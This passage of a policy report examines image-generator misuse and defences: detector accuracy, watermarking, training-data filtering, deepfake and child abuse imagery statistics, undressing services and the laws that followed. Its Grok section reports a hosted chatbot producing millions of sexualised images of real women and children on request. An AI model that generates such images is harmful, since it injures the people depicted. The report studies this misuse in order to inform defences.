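A generator's age seems to affect detection more than whether its weights are public. Both detectors do well on the two 2023 models, one open and one closed, and worse on all the newer ones. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026) similarly found that several older detectors performed close to chance on both the open FLUX.1 [dev] and the closed Midjourney 7.

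A detector's headline accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which generators it was tested on. *GenShield* (2026) reports 94.9%, but on a benchmark of older generators that includes DALL·E 2. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports that a detector called SAFE scored over 95% on three benchmarks and about 50% on three others.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when most pictures are real. Livernoche and colleagues examined about 2,000 social media images from around the 2025 Canadian election and found 163 fakes. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's own detector correctly classifies roughly 95% of both real and generated pictures. At that accuracy, a detector would catch about 155 of the fakes but also flag about 92 real pictures, so 37% of its flags would be wrong. That is good enough to choose pictures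 for a person to check, but a platform that deleted everything flagged would remove many real pictures.

### Does early access to the leader's pictures help?

Suppose a leading lab gives detector builders a large set of pictures on the day it demonstrates a model, and they need *c* months to build a detector. If the detector also works on the follower's pictures, the shortfall is *c* − *L*, and a lead of at least *c* months removes it. If it works only on the leader's pictures, the builders have to start again when the follower's model appears, and the shortfall is *c* however long the lead was.

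Most of the evidence so far supports the second case. The detector trained on Nano Banana images was nearly useless on images from the GPT model. The leader's own images are also the less urgent problem, as long as its model stays hosted.

*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) provides the best evidence for the first case. Its detector trained on pictures from a single generator and scored 99.7% and 96.0% on two benchmarks of generators it had not seen. It also scored at least 95% on pictures collected from the internet, where most earlier detectors scored 46–75%. Early access could become much more useful if other teams get similar results on the newest generators, but SAFE's record is a reason to wait for those tests.

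Detector builders can also collect training pictures from several sources. Livernoche and colleagues trained a modest network on almost a million pictures from 18 open and closed generators. On social media images, it reached an F1 score of 0.86, while the same type of network trained on an older dataset scored 0.08. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

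In 2022, detector builders might have learned more from latent diffusion, Stable Diffusion's open forerunner, than from DALL·E 2. A developer about to publish a model's weights can also help by sending detector builders images from the model first. Once the weights are out, anyone can generate as many training images as they need, so builders can start retraining their detectors that day.

OpenAI built a detector for its own DALL·E images but released it gradually. It had earlier withdrawn a detector for generated text that wasn't accurate enough, according to Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*.

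### Provenance marking

Provenance marking avoids guesswork by recording a picture's origin when it is made. One method attaches metadata, a short statement in the file that names the generator, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement is genuine and unaltered. Metadata can be lost when a website re-saves the picture, so developers may also add a watermark, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people can't see but a program can detect.

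Both methods work best on a hosted model, where the developer adds the mark before the user gets the picture. With open weights, the user can skip the marking step, just as they can switch off a filter. A developer can try to build the watermark into the weights, but users can train those further. As Livernoche and colleagues point out, watermarking depends on developers' cooperation, and the mark has to survive later editing.

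A valid mark is good evidence that a picture is generated, but a missing mark is almost no evidence that it is real. Laws that require marks have the same problem. Camera makers and news agencies can avoid it by signing genuine photographs, because that doesn't require forgers to cooperate. But it would take years for most cameras to do this, and unsigned photographs would remain common in the meantime.

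### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data is meant to protect people even after a model is running on someone else's computer. A model that was never trained on a certain kind of picture should be bad at generating it, and changing the model's settings can't add the missing ability. OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data for this reason, though it never published the model's weights.

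Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested how well filtering works. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. A classifier flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million training images (1.2%) as unsafe, in categories such as violence, nudity and self-harm. The researchers removed these images for one version of the model and duplicated them for others to raise the unsafe share. Each model made 1,000 pictures from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which try to elicit unsafe pictures. The table shows how many of these pictures the classifier judged unsafe for the four largest datasets.

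| Unsafe share of training data | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering made no difference to people with harmless requests and didn't measurably reduce picture quality. It made the model less useful to people who wanted unsafe pictures, but only by about a third, even when the unsafe share of the training data fell from 5% to zero.

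Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the results. With *p* as the unsafe percentage of the training data and *q* as the unsafe percentage of the output,

*q* = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

The curve rises steeply and then flattens, reaching half of the possible increase when only 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, so a filter has to be thorough. By this formula, cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 1% would lower the unsafe output from 26.3% to 21.3%, about half the reduction from removing every unsafe image. The proportion of unsafe images matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of 8 million, but 26.2% in a dataset of 1 million.

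The most surprising result is that unsafe output was still 16.6% after filtering. The classifier might have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers kept only images that four classifiers all labeled safe, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. Using generated training images might also have distorted the result, but a model trained on filtered real photographs produced more unsafe output, at 23.1%. The model can probably combine things it learned from safe pictures into an unsafe one. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings helped more than stricter filtering, lowering unsafe output to 9.6%.

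Filtering worked best for nudity and sexual content, where the model has to know what something looks like. It did little for hateful or humiliating pictures, which can consist entirely of ordinary things. The absolute figures depend on who is judging, as the four classifiers put the cleanest model's unsafe output anywhere from 9.2% to 19.3%. The study also excluded illegal material, such as sexual images of children, so it can't tell us how well filtering prevents that. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which publishes open models and provided some of the computing.)

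### What survives fine-tuning

Once the weights are public, a filtered model protects people only if the effect of filtering survives further training. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same as a model whose original data was 5% unsafe. The model with the most unsafe data rose from 26.4% to 32.2%, so filtering still reduced unsafe output, but by less. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic in general, including the unsafe ones.

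Nobody in this experiment tried to restore the missing ability. Someone who did try would presumably get further, and fine-tuning a large model can cost less than $50. Filtering therefore hinders casual misuse more than determined misuse.

Filtering training data also works only if developers do it. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Better image quality could explain some of this rise. The share of images containing nudity stayed flat, which would fit developers filtering sexual content and leaving most other categories alone. But a single capable model trained on unfiltered data can give everyone the ability that the others removed. Filtering also can't prevent many political fakes, because a model needs only ordinary photographs of people to produce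 a convincing picture of a politician shaking the wrong person's hand.

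## Observed misuse: when it came and which models it used

People began making sexual images of real people with Stable Diffusion almost as soon as they could download it. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the first celebrity fakes to 17 August 2022, five days before the official release. That date is uncertain, because the entry relies on one news report and the weights seem to have leaked about two days later. *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (Baio, 2022) reports that on 24 August, two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images from Stable Diffusion. Reddit cited its rule against non-consensual intimate media, and Baio presumed that the reason was a rush of fake nudes of famous women. By 8 September, CSET was reporting that users were sharing sexual images, including some of real people,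 on 4chan and Reddit.

Let *m* be the time from open release to the first documented abuse. A defence protects the first victims only if

*P* ≤ *L* + *m*

For Stable Diffusion, the lead time *L* was 138 days and the delay before the first misuse *m* was between −5 and 2 days, so a defence had to be ready within 133 to 140 days of OpenAI's demonstration to be in place for the first cases. But most of the abuse that researchers have since measured came one to three years later, so a defence that missed the deadline could still have protected many people.

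### What OpenAI could count

OpenAI could measure the misuse of DALL·E 2 because every picture passed through its own computers. In May 2022, Jang reported that under 0.05% of pictures downloaded or shared had been flagged, and that about 30% of those were confirmed as violations. That is no more than 15 confirmed violations of any kind per 100,000 pictures downloaded or shared. At September's 2 million pictures a day, the same rate would have meant up to 300 confirmed violations a day if users had downloaded or shared them all. The rate may well have changed once the public could sign up, but OpenAI was able to check whether it had.

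Stability AI had no way to produce such a figure for people running Stable Diffusion at home. Forum posts show some of the misuse, but not how many abusive pictures people kept to themselves or how many harmless ones they made. So nobody can calculate a rate for Stable Diffusion to compare with OpenAI's.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found ample evidence that people had used models derived from Stable Diffusion at scale to make sexual images of particular people. They knew of no such evidence for DALL·E 2, although researchers had got some sexual content past its filters.

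Hosting explains only part of the difference, because the two models also learned from different data. OpenAI had removed most sexual images before training DALL·E 2, while Stable Diffusion's training data contained a substantial amount of sexual material. DALL·E 2's good record from August 2022 onward is also partly due to Stable Diffusion, which gave anyone who wanted to make these images an easier option.

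### Models made to depict real people

Researchers can't see what people generate at home, but they can count the models people publish. Some of these are open models fine-tuned on photographs of one person. Many are on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and pictures. It had 10 million visitors a month in late 2023.

Three studies got very different counts of models. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) collected the descriptions of every model on the site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) focused on models of real people. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for models that their developers advertised for harmful purposes.

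| Study | Data up to | Where the researchers looked | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | All 87,042 models on Civitai | 20,490 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Civitai models that uploaders had labelled as showing well-known people | 34,439 |
| Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | Keyword searches on eight sites | 935 |

Hawkins and colleagues have the clearest figures on growth. The first model in their count appeared in November 2022, about three months after Stable Diffusion's release. Civitai opened that same month, so the delay may only reflect the wait for a convenient place to upload. By December 2024, users were adding almost 2,400 models of real people a month. The models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each. One user had uploaded 975 of them.

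Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a stronger family of open models came out. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 of the more popular fine-tuned models by hand. Of those based on Stable Diffusion, 7.3% depicted real people, compared with 29% of those based on the newer family. On Civitai, the newer family's models of real people had 722,000 downloads in about five months, nearly as many as the Stable Diffusion ones had had since the site opened (759,000). Civitai's own growth and easier fine-tuning probably explain some of this. Even so, the figures suggest that later improvements in open models led to more misuse, and that the lead that ended in August 2022 wasn't the only one that mattered.

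About 96% of the models of real people in this closer sample depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one person whose likeness appeared on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The study doesn't show how many people used these models for sexual images. About 15% of the 34,439 models had a suggestive label, and well under 1% had an explicit one. But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since one person may never use the file and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

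Wei and colleagues tried to measure the sexual share more directly. They took the 500 most common labels for models and the 500 most common for pictures, had ChatGPT group them by theme, and corrected the results by hand. By this method, 23.5% of the models were deepfakes and 17.0% were sexual, as were 72% of the site's 2.7 million pictures. These figures are probably too high, because a label as general as "realism" counted towards the deepfake theme and revealing clothing was enough for a picture to count as sexual.

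The overlap between the two themes is more informative. Wei and colleagues measured it with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when two labels are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For models, φ was 0.17. If *p* is the share of deepfake models and *q* the share of sexual models, the share that are both is

*pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

This gives 6.7% of all models. About 28% of the deepfake models were therefore also sexual, compared with 13% of the others. Specialised models are only part of the problem, since people made 37% of the sexual pictures with models not labelled as sexual.

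Wang and colleagues' much lower count of 935 does not mean the problem has nearly disappeared. They found 23,947 harmful models, about three quarters of them for sexual content, including 1,105 that they classified as putting minors in sexual contexts. Their method finds only models whose public descriptions match one of 99 keywords. They classified the results with GPT-5, which matched human experts' classifications about 90% of the time. They also counted each version and copy separately, so the number of distinct models is smaller.

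Stricter rules may explain some of the drop. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai did not clearly forbid models of real people. By 2026, all seven sites with published rules prohibited or restricted them.

Removing a model from one site often leaves copies elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the harmful models were still available after the original site had banned them. When Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site the next day. New harmful uploads to Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

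Moderation does seem to affect what is easy to find, though. Hawkins and colleagues found 799 models of real people among 7,119 Stable Diffusion models on Civitai, but only 11 among 3,872 on Hugging Face. The two sites attract different users, which may account for much of the gap. Civitai's ban on photorealistic models of minors is better evidence, because the site actively enforced it and the researchers found no such models there.

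Most uploaders earned little from this, as tips for all 34,439 models in Hawkins and colleagues' count came to roughly $1,500. But Civitai also lets users post paid requests for particular kinds of images, a system that *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines. Wang and colleagues traced one commercial operation that had completed 914 commissions for custom models.

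### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. It began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023, within months of Stable Diffusion's release, and published reports on it in October 2023 and July 2024. Offenders were already using AI to alter images of known victims by the time of the first report. The charity's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that by December 2025 its analysts had found one forum offering 202 models made to produce such imagery.

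How fast the problem is growing depends on what one counts. The table combines that report with the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The figures marked "about" follow from the foundation's statement that images and videos together rose by 14%.

| What the analysts counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
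|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | about −35% |

The enormous increase is in videos. The number of still images, the subject here, apparently fell by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video, or the analysts may have found fewer large collections. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that one creator can produce a large set of images of the same child. Finding or missing a few such sets could therefore change the total a lot.

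AI material is still a small part of the charity's work. It handled 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so the 491 AI reports were about one in 640. The true share is likely to be higher. Analysts can't see what people keep on their own machines or send through encrypted channels. They also recognise some AI images only because they know the child and that the scene never happened. A convincing image of a child they don't know could be counted as a photograph.

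American figures rose much more steeply. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The reports also cover other kinds of exploitation, such as written guides to grooming, so the fourteenfold increase is not a measure of images alone.

Hotlines can rarely tell which model made a picture, because the file often carries no record of it. The best evidence comes from offenders' own conversations. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open models offenders' "tool of choice", and its analysts have seen offenders warn one another that companies hosting models might identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use a hosted model. This is good evidence that hosting deters people who care about anonymity, but these forums attract such people, and careless offenders who use hosted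 services may never visit them.

The charity also cites an estimate that open models are several months behind hosted ones, and expects offenders to benefit as open models catch up. If that is right, a longer lead for hosted models delays more realistic versions of this material, even when it can't stop the material from being made.

### Commercial undressing services

Many abusers use undressing services instead of downloading a model. These services turn a photograph of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a fake nude. The research company Graphika counted 34 providers of synthetic sexual images whose websites had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, thirteen months after Stable Diffusion's release. Kamachee and colleagues cite these figures and add that spam advertising such services had grown by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. The visitor count doesn't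 measure how many people became customers, and nobody knows how many images they made.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a study by Gibson and colleagues (2025) of how 20 popular undressing websites presented themselves, what they offered and how they made money. Many of the sites targeted images of women, and some would also place a person in a sexual position.

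These services complicate the contrast between hosted and open models. Their owners can see every request and could refuse it, but they make money by accepting. Open weights make such a business cheaper to start, because the owner doesn't have to train a model. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the harmful models as online services.

It is harder to say how much of this trade depends on the 2022 releases. Undressing tools had been spreading since about 2017, and skilled users could make fake nudes in Photoshop before that. The relevant measure of a release is its marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the older tools took more skill or gave less consistent results, and that open diffusion models removed these limits. The growth in 2023 fits their account, but Graphika's figures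 don't show which services had switched to the new models.

The harm done is clearer than what caused it. The Internet Watch Foundation reports two cases. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of undressing apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and teenagers made up over 80% of those arrested.

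Surveys can find cases that hotlines miss, because they ask people directly. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. But a whole school can hear about one case, so the share of students who are victims must be much smaller.

### Grok: mass abuse of a hosted model

The largest burst of abuse on record came through Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and involved no open weights, leak or follower lab. People can call on Grok in public posts on the social network X, and in December 2025 xAI added image editing. On 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, users flooded the chatbot with requests to undress women and children in real photographs.

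Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They checked 525,000 of these images with two AI models, reviewed a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

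The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies a total of just over 3 million. Its definition was broader, covering men and children as well as women, and included images of people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and the group estimated from these that there were more than 23,000 in total. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

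Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. But even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate were abusive, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and said the following week that Grok's public account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikini images, though users could still make sexual images privately in the Grok app and on its website.

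To measure the misuse that remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, by looking at its most recent replies at random times. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could retrieve the images from 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as producing sexualised images of real people on request. After human annotation, the researchers estimated the number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with retrievable images. The model's count was therefore about three quarters too high, which is a reason for caution about figures that depend mainly on automated checks.

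The 3% could also be slightly low, because X or its users may have removed some of the missing images for being abusive. If all 1,436 missing conversations had been abusive, the share would have been 5.7%. Either figure is far below the share of sexualised images in January, but the two studies used different definitions, so the drop cannot be measured exactly.

About 86% of the remaining abusive conversations targeted one person. Of those targets, 81% presented as feminine and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

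Lead time doesn't help in a case like this, because the developer itself gave the public access, so any defence had to be ready on the day of the launch. Grok also let a user find a photograph, alter it and publish the result in a single exchange on the same network, where these used to be separate steps.

Because Grok was hosted, X could change its behaviour for everyone within about two weeks. Nobody could do the same for the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers. Hosting makes it possible to prevent misuse, but the company still has to choose to do it. OpenAI applied strict limits to DALL·E 2 from the start, while xAI added them to Grok only after an outcry, although both models were hosted.

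Outsiders could count the January images only because Grok had posted them publicly. They have no such counts for the app and the website. A company can measure misuse of a service it hosts, but the public may learn the result only if the company publishes it.

### Political deception and fraud

There is much less evidence of disinformation, which some experts feared in 2022, than of sexual abuse. Of the 23,947 harmful models that Wang and colleagues found, 20 were for political misinformation and 58 for spam and deception, together about 0.3% of the total.

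Those numbers are a poor measure of how often people try to deceive voters. A general model is often enough to show a politician in a false but ordinary scene. Counting specialised models therefore overstates sexual misuse relative to political deception, because sexual misuse more often requires fine-tuning. People also don't advertise political forgeries in the descriptions of the models used to make them.

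Documented campaigns have often relied on other media. In September 2026, researchers attributed an operation against Democratic candidates for the US Senate to a Russia-linked network. The operation used cloned celebrity voices and fake news videos, according to the AI Incident Database's page on *deepfaked celebrities*, whose entry on it lists no image model. Livernoche and colleagues did find generated pictures circulating around the 2025 Canadian election, but counting fakes doesn't show who believed them, whether they changed any votes, or whether they came from open models.

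Fraud is just as hard to trace. Wang and colleagues found one group that used deepfake and pornographic models to advertise tools for running large numbers of social media accounts. That connects open image models to a grey market, but it doesn't show that anyone used the images to commit fraud. The Internet Watch Foundation says only that AI may help criminals who extort money or images from teenagers.

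Counting incidents by their database labels can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database's automatic classifier filed the celebrity deepfakes of August 2022, an episode of sexual abuse, under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", although the entry describes no fraud.

A plausible reason why sexual abuse came first and political deception has been harder to find is that a political forger, after making a picture, still has to get it to people and convince them. A sexual fake can hurt the person it depicts even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. An open model that makes slightly unconvincing pictures is therefore good enough for an abuser, and proving that a picture is fake doesn't undo much of the harm.

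## The record of laws and other preparations

The most useful defences against sexual fakes are therefore laws that deter people from making or sharing them, and services that remove them quickly. A few existed when OpenAI demonstrated DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022, but most came years later.

### What was ready in April 2022

Several American states, including Texas, California and Virginia, had laws against certain deepfakes, according to RAND's *America May Not Be Ready for the Looming Tsunami of Deepfakes* (2022). These three states' laws were narrow. Texas's 2019 law on election fakes covered only videos, so it didn't apply to a forged photograph of a candidate. Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images to cover fakes in 2019, and since 2020 California had let people sue over sexual fakes of themselves. No federal law specifically covered sexual fakes of adults.

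Since the 1990s, long before AI could generate realistic images, British law has banned "pseudo-photographs" of child sexual abuse, which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. AI images therefore needed no new law, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* confirms that generating or possessing them was already a crime. But the ban also meant that developers risked prosecution if they tested whether their models would produce such images, so the government later proposed allowing safety tests.

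South Korea made it a crime in 2020 to create or share sexual deepfakes. Mass deepfake abuse in its schools came to light four years later, so the law didn't guarantee protection.

Some technical defences existed too. StopNCII, a service launched in December 2021, lets an adult compute a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, and participating platforms block matching uploads. The service can't help victims who don't know the image exists. An industry group had published a standard for signed metadata in January 2022, but hardly any cameras or websites used it.

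Most of the defences that were ready applied to finished pictures, whichever tool had made them, and almost none applied to the release of a model.

### Eshoo's letter and its critics

On 22 September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, Representative Anna Eshoo of California wrote to the national security adviser and the head of the White House science office, asking them to act on "unsafe" releases of this kind. She said that people had already used the model to make pictures of badly beaten Asian women and sexual images of real people, and that Stability AI should have foreseen it. She urged the officials to use any power they had, including export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technical information abroad. She also asked them to tell her what further powers they needed.

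Eshoo objected to a release without what she considered hard restrictions, not to sharing AI in general. She had promoted a national research cloud to give more scientists access to computers and data.

Her letter came 169 days after OpenAI's demonstration, when anyone could already download the weights, and no export control on image models followed. Export controls could not have recalled the copies already downloaded, and American rules generally exempt published technology. Stability AI was based in London, and Rombach's research group was in Munich. To stop the release, the United States would have had to act before August 2022, probably with British and German help.

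Ryan Khurana replied on 10 October in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that governments should punish people who use a tool illegally and leave the tool alone, unless its maker intended the harm. He compared Stable Diffusion to Photoshop and pointed out that developers had built many products on it in under two months. He also expected the same technology to help detect and remove illegal pictures. (Khurana was chief of staff at WOMBO.ai, a company that sold generative AI, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome.)

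Punishing misuse afterwards only works if the misuse is a crime. In October 2022, publishing a sexual fake of an adult was not clearly a crime in most of the United States, and it did not become a federal crime until 31 months later. Khurana's approach therefore also needed new laws, though different ones from those Eshoo wanted.

The RAND researchers wrote on 10 November that it was too late to stop the technology and that Americans might not be ready for it. They had asked more than 2,000 people to pick out the deepfake from a set of videos, and the participants were wrong over a third of the time. Computer science students at a leading university were wrong more than 20% of the time. Middle school students did better than adults, including the educators who might have to teach them. Because the test used videos, it is only a rough guide to how well people could have spotted fake still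 pictures, but it is one of the few measures of public readiness from that year.

In May 2023, almost nine months after the release, Stability AI asked a Senate subcommittee to consider technical standards, licence terms and good practice before regulation, and to distinguish between companies that supply computing power, those that supply models and those that supply applications (Stability AI, 2023). The company was still putting standards for content authenticity in place at the time.

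### China and the European Union

China was the first to bring new rules into force, mainly because it had started early. In January 2022, its internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for media that AI has generated or altered. It issued the final rules that November, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Services must verify their users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a service lets people edit someone's face or voice, it must tell them to get that person's consent. More detailed labelling rules followed in September 2025. Both sets apply to companies that offer a service, so they do little about a person running a downloaded model at home.

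The European Commission had started even earlier, proposing the AI Act in April 2021 with a duty to disclose deepfakes. Legislators later added a duty for developers to mark generated content in a machine-readable format. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the marking duty applied only from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave systems already on the market another four months. Most existing image generators therefore had until 2 December 2026, more than four and a half years after DALL·E 2. According to the text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the marks only have to be as robust as is technically feasible.

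The same amendment banned tools that undress people in images or generate child sexual abuse material. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar one. Legislators agreed on the text in May and adopted it in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

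An AI system falls under the ban if its developer intended it to make such images. It can also fall under the ban if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical changes, and the developer has not taken adequate precautions. It is arguable whether this would have covered Stable Diffusion. Turning off its filter was easy and hardly counts as a significant change, but training it further on photographs of one person might. The amendment's preamble lists cleaning the training data among the possible precautions. It also says that what a developer must do about later misuse depends partly on how the system was released, for example as open source, presumably because developers can't update copies on other people's computers.

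The ban also covers using AI to make these images, but the Act's rules for users leave out personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes abusive pictures at home is therefore subject mainly to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky points out that the higher of the two is the limit for large companies and the lower is the limit for small ones. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000.

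Enforcement has barely begun. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online that afternoon, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which had apparently gone offline, was under Estonian law. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the authorities had not used the months since July to prepare to enforce it quickly. Ireland's AI Office, which will deal with several of the largest technology companies, was only five months old, and the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines.

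### The United States

The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in June 2024 and President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Knowingly publishing a real or synthetic intimate image of someone without their consent became a federal crime that day, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The law does not punish making a fake of an adult and keeping it, so someone who makes one with a downloaded model breaks the law only by publishing it or threatening to.

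Platforms had another year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give victims a way to request an image's removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. It reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X of them the week before the deadline, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). The day after the deadline, it warned 12 undressing sites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

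In its letters, the FTC stressed that it had not formally found any violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain about platforms that missed the 48-hour limit. Public enforcement of the platform duties so far seems limited to warnings and requests for complaints.

Almost every state also has criminal deepfake rules, according to IAPP. Minnesota went further and banned undressing technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemned undressing apps but agreed with xAI that the law was far too broad. Legislators who target the tool instead of the published picture are more likely to face a long fight over free speech, which adds to the preparation time.

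### Britain

Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became a crime in England and Wales in January 2024, and making one, even without sharing it, became a crime in February 2026. The second law is especially relevant to open models because it covers what a person does at home, although the police may never find out.

The Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, extends the law to the tools by creating an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. These models were still legal when the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet appeared in May. For almost four years after Stable Diffusion's release, police could therefore charge someone with possessing the pictures but not with possessing the model that made them. Only some of the Act came into force in June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing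 Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the section on these models as not yet in force.

The Act also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply undressing tools. On 15 October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police forces guidance on these offences, which suggests the government was close to using them.

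In November, the regulator Ofcom proposed tougher rules for platforms on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

### The power Eshoo asked for

The American government eventually used export controls against the release of AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's general-purpose models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues (2026) wrote that, as they understood it, the requirement applied worldwide to any transfer to a foreign person and could also restrict use inside the United States. The models were still unavailable six days after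 the requirement was imposed.

The department relied on a law from 2018, so it had the basic power throughout the DALL·E 2 episode. No one used that power in this way until 50 months after OpenAI's demonstration, and image generation was not the reason. The letter's four signatories, from both parties, asked whether the department had followed the required procedures and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had similar capabilities.

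Anthropic's models were hosted, so the company could cut off access. The same order would have achieved much less against Stable Diffusion in September 2022. A government that wants to use this power on an open model has to act before the weights are public, so it needs to know about the model in advance.

### Platforms, hotlines, newsrooms and schools

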